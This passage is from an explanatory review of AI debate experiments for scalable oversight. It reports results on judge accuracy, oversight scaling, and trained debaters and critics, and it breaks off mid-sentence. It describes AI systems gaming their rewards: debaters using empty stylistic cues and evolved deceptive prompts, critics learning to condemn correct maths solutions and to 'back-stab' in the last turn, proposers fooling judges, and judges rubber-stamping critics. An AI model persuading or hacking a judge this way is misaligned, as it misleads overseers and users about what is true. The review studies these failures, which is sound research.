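In the three pairs that gained, judges checked between 78% and 100% of the time, with or without a critic. The drop for gpt-oss is far too large to be sampling error, but an AI reviewer assigned the labels, and no person verified a sample of them.

The two failing judges checked less, but their accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have replaced their own work with the opinion of a critic about as reliable as they were. The experiment cannot show which condition matters more, because the same two pairs failed both. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, so they call the explanation a well-supported hypothesis rather than a law.

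A later analysis by Elasky and colleagues makes the good judges look less independent. The 35B judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the Qwen 122B critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They write that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", despite instructions to check. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder problems, so recall would have fallen somewhat anyway. Still, a judge can appear to check a solution while only repeating the critic's conclusion. The judge and critic in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors.

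### Do rebuttals add anything?

In the pairs that gained, the whole benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the original experiments, judges who read only the opening reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

This is awkward for the theory of debate, which relies on repeated replies to narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. The results on code and logic support asking a second model for an independent review, but provide little evidence on whether an exchange of arguments exposes lies. The later turns may have helped little because these problems are too simple to need a long exchange, or because nobody had trained the debaters to use those turns well. Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals could still be useful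 during training even if they don't change verdicts in debates between finished models.

In a comment on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help, rather than adversarial debate. The authors agreed that it was not adversarial, since nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. The format is therefore a fairer comparison with ordinary consultancy, but a poor test of the prediction that rewarding debaters for winning leads to deception.

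The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because judges approve fewer solutions when there is a critic. The authors responded by reporting plain accuracy, which debate raised by between 2.5 and 10.8 or 10.9 percentage points in the five cases that gained. All five gains were statistically significant. Debate therefore helped in these cases on both measures, though the size of the benefit depended on the measure, particularly on maths.

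### What happens as the gap widens?

These experiments used judges that were only moderately weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what would happen with larger gaps. They had models of many strengths debate and judge on 20 questions from each of four sets, and gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. They compared both ratings with a rough measure of the model's general ability, its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

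On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but a debater's ability barely affected how often the judge was wrong. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because stronger debaters did not mislead the judge more often. The result is still less favourable than the hidden-text result, because stronger debaters did not make the judge more accurate either. Greater accuracy would have lowered their ratings for defeating the judge, but these stayed flat.

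The researchers also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. They chose the number of steps that worked best for a gap of 400 Elo points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. They compared debate with three other games: finding a hidden culprit in the party game Mafia, finding sabotage in code, and stopping a simulated AI from escaping.

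| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Sabotaged code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate appears far ahead of the other games because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins those games. At this gap, debate's estimated success rate is less than two percentage points above guessing. It falls further as the gap widens and levels off near 50%. By these estimates, a judge far weaker than the debaters learns almost nothing from them.

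The estimate is an extrapolation that assumes the fitted trends continue in straight lines. The models in the study spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so no judge faced debaters 400 points above it. Engels and colleagues instructed their debaters to take opposite sides but did not train them to win. They note that more advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, which their version of the game does not allow for.

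## Training language models to win debates about hidden stories

Researchers at Anthropic in 2023 and New York University in 2024 trained the debaters themselves, rather than using best-of-N to select their arguments. The debates were about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. At Anthropic, the judge's accuracy rose as the researchers trained it, but making the debaters more persuasive had no strong effect on accuracy. The New York University researchers did not train the judge further as the debaters learned to win, and its accuracy rose by four percentage points.

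### Anthropic's 2023 training runs

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described using reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 as debaters. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so these debates had only one round. Each debater wrote an argument for its assigned answer without seeing the other side's. Software marked which quotations were genuine.

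The judge scored each answer. The winning argument received a reward equal to the gap between the two scores, and the losing argument received an equal penalty. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

At first the researchers trained only the debaters, who learned a trick for defending wrong answers. They would begin by saying that the other answer might appear correct at first glance, but that a closer look favoured their own. Replying to a reader's question, Radhakrishnan called such phrases "simple stylistic cues that the judge really liked". The phrases contain no evidence about the story, so this is the kind of persuasion that critics of debate had predicted.

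The problem disappeared when the researchers also trained the judge to pick the correct answer from the debaters' arguments, using questions with known answers. But developers will not have known answers for the questions debate is meant to settle. Radhakrishnan therefore proposed a harder test for later work: train a judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new task.

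The table shows accuracy on 500 questions kept out of training. The judge in the last column saw only the question and the two answers, and had the same training questions.

| Training steps | Judge reading both arguments | Judge reading no arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure in the middle column is an average over debaters of every strength, so the rise reflects a better judge. The debaters also became more persuasive, and best-of-N made them even more so. But the judge was not clearly more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were too weak to show such an effect.

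The judge also did much worse when one debater was stronger than the other. A skilled liar could then beat a less skilled honest debater, although this happened less with the most heavily trained judge. Debates between copies of the same model avoid the problem because both sides are equally skilled.

### Imitation followed by self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a much smaller debater, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was more capable, and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. Each debate had two turns, and both sides wrote at the same time.

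The debater first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier experiments. Students had written 564 of these for the 2023 human debates, and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 had written the rest. The researchers then used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. They produced the pairs through self-play:

1. The model debated a copy of itself, and the researchers chose one side to vary.
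2. That side wrote two speeches on each turn instead of one, so the debate branched into four versions.
3. The judge read each version and estimated the probability that this side's answer was correct.
4. Each second speech received the probability from its own version as its score. Each opening speech received the average from the two versions that followed it.
5. Training made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring speech in each pair.

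The standard method, direct preference optimisation, records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. For two speeches with scores a and b, they trained the debater towards this preference for the first:

preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(a − b)))

If the scores are 0.80 and 0.60, the target preference is about 80%. If the scores are 0.61 and 0.60, the target is about 52%, so the model learns almost nothing from a near tie.

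The researchers ran two rounds of this training, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. They trained consultants the same way, but rewarded them for convincing a judge who heard nobody else. Neither reward used the answer key. A penalty kept each model close to its starting point, so this training probably changed the debaters less than a long run of reinforcement learning would.

### Why a calibrated judge matters

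Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell in consultancy, but this may have been because their AI judge was unusually trusting. It sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called the judge far too easy for consultants to exploit.

GPT-4-Turbo had the same weakness in the new experiment. Before the researchers trained it as a judge, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, so its accuracy could be at most 78%, even if it accepted every correct answer. It was also overconfident, with probabilities clustered near 0% and 100%, so they were a poor guide to which of two speeches was slightly better.

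The researchers trained the judge to reproduce earlier judges' verdicts and confidence levels on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. They estimated that about 10% of those verdicts were wrong. They wanted the judge to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and to start from even odds that a consultant is defending the correct answer.

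Before preference training, the new judge accepted only 36% of the answers that consultants defended. Afterwards, it accepted about half, but its accuracy did not change measurably, because the consultants had become more convincing to about the same extent for right and wrong answers. The earlier decline in accuracy therefore seems to depend on how readily the judge accepts consultants' answers, so it is weaker evidence that persuasion without an opponent always makes judges less accurate.

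### A small gain in accuracy

To measure skill, the researchers held a tournament between versions of the debater saved at different points in training. The version that had only imitated speeches won 31% of its matches, and the fully trained version won 67%. The fully trained version won 82.5% of the matches between the two.

The researchers then had each version debate a copy of itself on 433 new questions. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one that had only imitated speeches (p < 10⁻⁶). No such gain appeared in consultancy. The debate result contradicts the prediction that training debaters to win makes judges less accurate, at least for these models and this amount of training.

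Most of the added persuasiveness still helped both sides equally. Winning 82.5% of matches corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. A rise in the judge's accuracy from 75% to 79%, for example, would widen the honest side's lead over the dishonest side by only about 40 points. The comparison is rough because each tournament match consisted of two debates with the sides swapped.

The very small p-value also doesn't account for how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training, because all the trained versions came from the final round of one training process.

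### Evidence from both sides or refutation?

Debate gives the judge a case for each answer, lets the judge compare them, and lets each side attack the other. Arnesen and colleagues tested two new kinds of consultancy to separate these effects. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

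Averaging helps because it cancels out a judge's general tendency to trust or distrust consultants. Suppose a trusting judge sees an 80% chance that the consultant defending the correct answer is right, and a 60% chance that the consultant defending the wrong answer is right. Both consultants win if they are judged separately. But the second judgment implies a 40% chance for the correct answer, so averaging the two gives it 60% and it wins.

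The table gives the judge's accuracy for all the trained versions. The researchers also asked one debater, trained only to imitate speeches, which answer it would rather defend. It chose the correct answer on 66% of the questions, and the last two columns separate those questions from the rest.

| Format | All questions | Debater chose correctly | Debater chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
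| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points. Hearing a case for each answer accounts for about four of these, and reading the two cases side by side for another three. Everything else about debate, including refutation, accounts for only two. Debate's lead over double consultancy was larger on questions where the debater would have chosen the wrong answer, which is where a supervisor most needs help.

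A further experiment suggests that refutation contributed little even to those last two points. The researchers trained separate models for single-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other. Judges were as accurate with these as with two-turn debates, which fits the later finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals changed few verdicts on code and logic.

One published transcript shows why the rebuttals may have been so uninformative. The debaters disagreed about whether a family in a science fiction story was travelling to do missionary work or to make money. In the second turn, each used almost the same phrase to accuse the other of misinterpreting a character's words, and each claimed that the story never mentioned the kind of motive its opponent proposed. A judge who cannot read the story has little basis for deciding which accusation is fair.

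The experiment therefore provides little evidence that opponents help judges by exposing lies. It does not disprove the idea either, because an 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at refuting arguments. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the debaters' replies were weak or the judge failed to use good ones.

### What an opponent contributes during training

The single-turn experiment did show a benefit from training against an opponent. With one turn, a debate and a double consultancy look identical to the judge, who reads one speech for each answer. The only difference is that researchers trained the debaters to beat an opposing speech and the consultants to convince a judge who read no other speech.

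Judges were equally accurate in the two formats at the start of training. From halfway through, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. The difference was statistically significant except in comparisons with the final consultant.

The models also learned to use quotations differently. In the two-turn experiment, the fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before preference training. The consultant used 70% fewer quotations, although that trend was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-evidenced one, a comparison that a consultant never faces in training.

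This may help explain why the Anthropic runs found no similar gain. In those runs, the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant as the debaters improved, so stronger debaters did not show the judge more of the story.

To check whether the models had only learned to persuade one judge, the researchers showed the same arguments to GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the judge used to train them. Both judges were OpenAI models and may share weaknesses, so the debaters' high correlation is less reassuring than it seems.

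These results suggest that the opponent plays a more limited role than the original theory proposed. Competition seems to have discouraged empty arguments during training, and verified quotations probably did too, but the debaters' explicit attacks on each other did not help the judge.

In both experiments, the researchers assigned the answers and measured whether the judge chose correctly. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said researchers still had to show that debate could make the trained models themselves more accurate. Kenton and colleagues later tested this on maths problems and found that the first debater's accuracy stayed at its peak as debate training continued.

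### Evolving prompts for persuasion or for truth

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared rewarding debaters for winning with rewarding them for helping the judge, which the New York experiment did not do. The researchers changed the debaters' instructions but not the models themselves. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters and again hid QuALITY stories from the judge.

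The researchers began with 35 short prompts in seven categories, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One prompt was an instruction to the debater to use logical deduction, and another was an instruction to invent data. In each generation, the prompts competed in a tournament. The researchers then discarded the lower-rated half of each category and had a language model write new variants of the rest. As a control, they kept the lower-rated half instead in one category of deliberately bad prompts.

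In the persuasion version, the researchers rated each prompt by how often it won. In the truth version, they paired prompts into teams and rated each team by how often the judge found the correct answer. After 20 generations, they tested the 15 highest-rated entries on new questions.

The main measure was the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones. A large gap suggests that the prompts suited the training questions too closely. The gap was lower for persuasion in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. These are the gaps at the two extremes, in percentage points:

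| Model size | Training questions | Persuasion | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3 | −2.27 | 11.67 |
| 32B | 3 | 1.52 | 3.33 |
| 72B | 3 | −7.11 | 2.59 |
| 7B | 100 | −0.37 | 0.22 |
| 32B | 100 | −0.29 | −1.90 |
| 72B | 100 | −0.41 | 2.77 |

The largest difference, 13.94 points, comes from the smallest model with only three training questions. With so few questions, a team of prompts can get a high truth rating by luck and then do worse on new questions. With 100 questions, the differences were much smaller, and the 32B model's gap was smaller with truth.

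Even a consistent difference would be weak evidence about which goal produces more accurate judges. The persuasion tournament never used the answer key, so it had little opportunity to overfit to the correct answers, and we would expect a gap near zero between training and new questions. A method can also have a small gap because it does equally badly on both sets. Accuracy on new questions is more relevant, and Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion often matched or exceeded truth there, though truth often did better on the training questions.

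The experiment also supports a link between persuasiveness and accuracy. In one run with the 7B model and ten questions, prompts with higher persuasion ratings led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. But the calculation included the deliberately bad prompts, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between incompetent debaters and competent ones. That difference is weak evidence about what happens when competent debaters become more persuasive.

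The best evidence for the critics came from comparing the categories. In an example run with the 7B model and 100 questions, rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. In a published example of how deceptive prompts evolved, "You lie" was replaced by long instructions to claim unmatched expertise and stress that other experts agreed. Neither tactic requires evidence from the story, and the judge's published instructions did not mention verified quotations.

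A prompt's category does not show how much a debater lied, so debaters given deceptive prompts may still have made some useful arguments. The debaters, judge and prompt writer also came from the same family of models, so the prompts may have exploited weaknesses specific to it. Reedi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone, because doing so can reward deceptive strategies.

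## Critics that learned to condemn correct solutions

In the training runs of 2023 and 2024, researchers told each debater which answer to defend. In 2026 Lennie Wells, Joan Velja, Shi Feng and Jacob Pfau used reinforcement learning to train a proposer that wrote its own solutions and a critic that argued against them. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct ones so forcefully that a weak judge began rejecting them. This is the clearest example so far of debate rewarding persuasion over truth, as its critics had predicted.

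### Training a proposer against a critic

In the two-turn version, the proposer proposes a solution to a maths problem and the critic responds before the judge decides. The four-turn version adds a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic.

The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition questions. The debaters were Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. One group of runs used a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the other used the same Qwen model as the debaters.

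Wells and colleagues compared debate with two ways of training a proposer without an opponent. They expected consultancy to give the lowest accuracy, because a weak judge's verdicts are unreliable and the proposer might learn to exploit them. They expected the highest accuracy from a proposer rewarded according to the true answers.

Each training step ran 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems. The researchers estimated that 100 steps of the four-turn version cost about $250.

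### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate finished between consultancy and training on true answers, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the four methods performed similarly. That judge could already separate right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

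By contrast, the Llama judge's own accuracy fell a lot after about 50 steps of the four-turn run, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge did the same, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. For example, it would insist that a solution was incomplete and was not a full proof. The problems asked for an answer, not a proof, so the critic could make this complaint about almost any solution without finding a mistake.

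In the four-turn run, the critic also learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the final statement. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab strategy. The proposer can't rebut the criticism because it comes after the proposer's last turn.

Critics of debate had described this sequence. Here the judge was susceptible to emphatic language, and the rules also ended the debate before the opponent could expose the trick.

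### How a proposer can learn from a judge that is usually wrong

The proposer kept improving because this kind of training compares attempts at the same problem. The researchers subtracted the average reward for the eight attempts from each attempt's reward. A judge that rejects nearly everything lowers all eight rewards, but correct attempts still score above that average if the judge rejects them a little less often than the wrong ones.

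The following figures are invented to show the effect:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Share of correct solutions the judge accepts | 90% | 25% |
| Share of wrong solutions the judge accepts | 30% | 5% |
| Judge accuracy | 82% | 39% |

Late in training, the judge accepts 20 of the 80 correct solutions and rejects 19 of the 20 wrong ones, so only 39 of its 100 verdicts are right. It is still five times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one.

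Suppose four of the eight attempts at a problem are correct. Early in training, a correct attempt has an expected reward of 0.90 and the average across all eight is 0.60, so its advantage is 0.30. Late in training, its expected reward is 0.25 and the average is 0.15, so its advantage is 0.10. Training still favours correct solutions, but only a third as strongly. If the judge gives one verdict per attempt, it will reject all eight about a quarter of the time, and the proposer will then learn nothing from that problem.

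If the critic became so persuasive that the judge accepted correct and wrong solutions equally often, training would no longer push the proposer toward correct ones. If the critic's attacks worked better on correct solutions than on wrong ones, training would make the proposer worse. Neither happened in the runs that Wells and colleagues reported, but both become more likely as the judge's accuracy falls.

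Researchers disagree about how much a dishonest critic matters. Kenton and colleagues plan to give users only the proposer's first answer, so they mostly do not mind what the critic does as long as that answer improves. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer and accept that it may lie. Wells and colleagues raise a similar argument more tentatively.

But without an answer key, developers who saw the judge rejecting more solutions could not easily tell whether the critic was finding real errors or fooling the judge. They could occasionally test the critic on questions with known answers, though it might behave differently on those.

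Self-play raises another concern, because the model that writes solutions for users may also have spent half its training learning to condemn correct work. Wells and colleagues measured whether the solutions were correct and left honesty to later research, so their results do not show whether the habit persists when the model is not acting as a critic.

### Who speaks last?

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate more than the models. The critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution, so it gained nothing by being honest about a correct one. It also spoke last in both versions of the debate. Because the behaviour appeared with both judges, they expect to see it in other models and on other tasks under the same rules.

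They suggest two repairs: penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is unfounded, and having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether such changes would lead to reliable rules or just a series of new tricks. The penalty also requires someone to decide which criticisms are unfounded, and a judge that believes the critic's accusations is poorly suited to do that.

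A forum post from May 2026, *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety*, responds to this project by describing American policy debate, a competitive school and college format. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in their closing speeches, and the side defending the proposition speaks last. If the judge enforced the ban on new arguments, a critic that had agreed with a solution could not suddenly declare it wrong in its closing speech.

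In a reply to the post, Elasky suggested letting either debater give up some of its reward for another round, an idea from Barnes and Christiano's work in 2020. A falsely accused proposer could then use the extra round to respond. This would discourage critics from saving weak attacks for the end, although honest proposers would have to give up some of their reward to answer them.

Former competitive debaters in the same discussion doubted that human rules would hold up under training. David Africa, who has won and judged major tournaments, described speakers who talk very fast or misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it. Elasky added that the most competitive formats have lost nearly all their rules except the speaking times and the two sides.

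*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues suggesting that judging with a varied jury could reduce the harm from systematic errors. But the Llama and Qwen judges both became more likely to reject correct solutions, so a jury of those two models might have had the same problem.

Wells and colleagues are cautious about the gain in proposer accuracy. Their charts show a single training run for each method, although they report that other experiments gave consistent results. They put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They also did not test each part of the design separately, so they could not say whether an untrained critic would have helped the proposer as much.

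Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen debater had nearly mastered these problems before training began. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit rather than from getting better at maths.

These caveats do less to weaken the evidence of judge hacking, because the finding that judges increasingly rejected correct solutions does not depend on a comparison with consultancy. The transcripts also show how the critic got them to do so.

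### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

Arcadia Alignment, in a 2026 project that also involved Pfau, tested how much a critic helps before and after optimisation. The researchers did not train either debater. They extended best-of-N so that they could select the strongest arguments for both sides, as follows:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a problem.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
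3. The judge reads each exchange and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is the score.
4. For each solution, the researchers calculate the average score it would get if the critic drew m critiques at random and used the most damaging one.
5. They then calculate how often the proposer would end up with a correct solution if it drew n solutions and kept the one with the highest average score.

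Raising n applies more pressure to the proposer, and raising m applies more to the critic. The calculation in the last step uses a simple formula. If the researchers rank N solutions from worst to best by score, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked r is:

chance = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ

With n = 10, the chance of ending up with a solution from the bottom half of the ranking is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

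An invented example shows why the critic's choice could matter. Suppose the judge gives a polished but wrong solution a score of 0.9 and a correct one 0.7. Three separate critiques of the wrong solution reduce its score to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The third critique has the largest effect because it contains a counterexample. Three separate critiques of the correct solution reduce its score to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5.

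Without a critic, the judge prefers the wrong solution. If the critic picks a critique at random, the wrong solution still leads on average, 0.60 to 0.53. If the critic always picks the most damaging critique, the correct solution leads 0.5 to 0.3.

The longest version needs about 52,500 debater responses per question, at a cost of roughly $500, so the main experiment used only 28 questions. These were programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof. Most debates were between copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a Qwen model as judge. To leave room for improvement, the researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly no more than 60% of the time.

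Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised proposer accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, the judge became more confident in the selected solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Light selection was enough to produce this judge hacking, without any training.

Adding a critic countered this on the programming problems and the proofs. The judge accepted fewer solutions, and more of the selected ones were correct. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

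The researchers also tested a proposer without a critic, giving it as many extra thinking tokens as the critique and rebuttal had used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, so its benefit there did not come only from more computation. On the proofs, the extra thinking worked better than debate.

Optimising the critic made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks. A critic that just followed its instructions helped about as much as one that picked its most damaging critique from ten.

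The instructions in this experiment forbade the critic from conceding, even when a solution was correct, which helps explain what went wrong for Wells and colleagues. A critic that attacks every solution can still help a judge if its attacks on wrong solutions are more convincing than its attacks on correct ones. The problem arises when training produces attacks that also convince the judge to reject correct solutions. Best-of-N is much less likely to produce such attacks.

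The researchers call their result on critic optimisation inconclusive. Selecting the most damaging critiques leaves fewer of them to average over, which adds noise and could hide a small benefit. A better critic may also have had little left to improve, because an ordinary one already prevented most of the judge hacking.

A follow-up by one of the researchers compared two uses for extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Using the extra critiques to find the most damaging one added very little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals. The critic therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving the judge several reviews of each solution, which is closer to getting second opinions than to the contest that debate theory describes.

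In training, however, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. This result came from preliminary tests for a larger run that limited the length of critiques. A proposer in training has many steps to discover what such a critic misses, rather than the one chance it gets when choosing from ten solutions.

### A real flaw with the wrong number

The transcripts suggest that a critic's success depended on whether it could find a case where the program failed. When Arcadia Alignment optimised the critic, accuracy rose on five of ten programming problems, and on those five the stronger critiques more often gave a numerical counterexample.

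In one of those problems, a walker starts at the centre of a star with N arms, each M steps long, and repeatedly moves to a random neighbouring point. The program has to calculate the average number of moves the walker needs to visit every point. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the right answer of 20 for the question's example, where N = 2 and M = 2.

In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a star with two arms of length 1. It worked out the true answer as 6, which matches the formula, and concluded that the formula was right by accident. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic tested the same case but said that the true answer was 4 and that the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

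The correct answer is 5, because the walker's first move takes it to one end of a line of three points, and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. Both critiques were wrong about the answer. The stronger one happened to be right that the formula fails, and the judge reached the correct verdict after reading a false calculation.

Arcadia Alignment presents this as a case where optimisation helped, and it did help the judge reject a wrong solution. But optimisation selected the critique because the judge found it convincing, and its arithmetic was no better than the weak critique's. If the formula had been correct, a similar confident miscalculation could have persuaded the judge to reject it.

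When a critic cannot find the flaw, choosing its most persuasive critique mostly means choosing the most confident one. On another programming problem, where optimising the critic reduced accuracy, even the strongest critique contained no counterexample. The critic worked through two sets of numbers, found that the program handled both, and still claimed that other numbers would break it.

### A design that failed to train

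Prover-estimator debate, the variant designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, does not reward the second debater, called the estimator, for condemning everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set out the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The prover makes a claim and divides it into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with one of the smaller claims.

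The prover gains when the estimates are wrong, so an estimator that gave every claim a low probability would lose whenever the prover was telling the truth. The estimator also only needs to give probabilities that are right on average, so it does not have to locate the mistake in an obfuscated argument.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play a version of it. The prover claimed that a particular answer to a question about a QuALITY story was correct, divided the claim into parts, and chose the part it thought the estimator was most wrong about. It repeated this until the remaining claim was simple enough to check. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, then checked that claim several times in place of a human judge, and the majority verdict was used.

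The researchers began with two copies of a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. They trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, which penalises each estimate by:

penalty = (y − p)²

Here p is the estimated probability, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that answers 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for finding poor estimates and for reaching correct answers.

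Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence, which measures how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's, hardly changed during training. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, with rewards close to zero.

A published debate from the 3-billion-parameter model shows some of the difficulty. The prover broke its claim into parts that had little to do with the original claim. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every stage, even though it had access to the story.

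Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favour honesty in theory do not automatically produce it in training. They describe the failure as structural, not just a result of using small models. Their experiment is weak evidence for the general point, but the point is sound, and Irving and colleagues had already warned in 2018 that training might not settle on the best strategy.

The researchers updated the prover only once every five rounds, so it received about 20 updates in a run of 100 rounds, and a penalty discouraged it from moving away from the original model. Its rewards also depended on noisy verdicts that were only weakly related to whether its claims were correct. Because the prover barely changed, the experiment cannot show which strategies the game would reward after successful training.

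Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover's rewards were negative and its behaviour did not change, which does not support this claim. The debates were also too short for the long, obfuscated arguments that the design is meant to handle. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they have not refuted the theory. They suggest first training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then holding it fixed so that the prover has a stable opponent to learn from.

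## Google DeepMind's comparison of training with and without an opponent

In 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the same model on the same maths problems with and without a critic. Without a critic, the model learned to fool its judge and its solutions eventually got worse. With a critic, its solutions improved and stayed accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls this the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking. But the team had to limit critics to 150 words, because critics without a limit also learned to fool the judge.

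### Three ways to reward one model

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The researchers used half of the problems for training and the other half for testing. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the solutions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

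The researchers compared three sources of reward:

- **No opponent:** The judge read the proposer's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers ran this version three times.
- **A critic:** The judge also read a short critique before deciding. There were four of these runs, three with different word limits and one with different instructions for the critic.
- **True answers:** A program compared the final answer with the answer key, without a judge. The researchers ran this version once, as an approximate upper limit.

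In the first two versions, the researchers used the true answers only for measurement. One model played both proposer and critic, and could reason privately at any length before writing the text the judge would see.

To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which falls both when a judge approves too many wrong solutions and when it rejects too many correct ones:

coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

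TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge approves. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.69. If the proposer then learns to sound more convincing without producing better solutions, the judge might approve 69 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.93, but the coefficient falls to 0.33.

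### A small gain at the peak and a larger one afterwards

The table gives the highest accuracy that the proposer reached on held-out problems.

| Source of reward | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.63% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Adding a critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge instead of an answer key:

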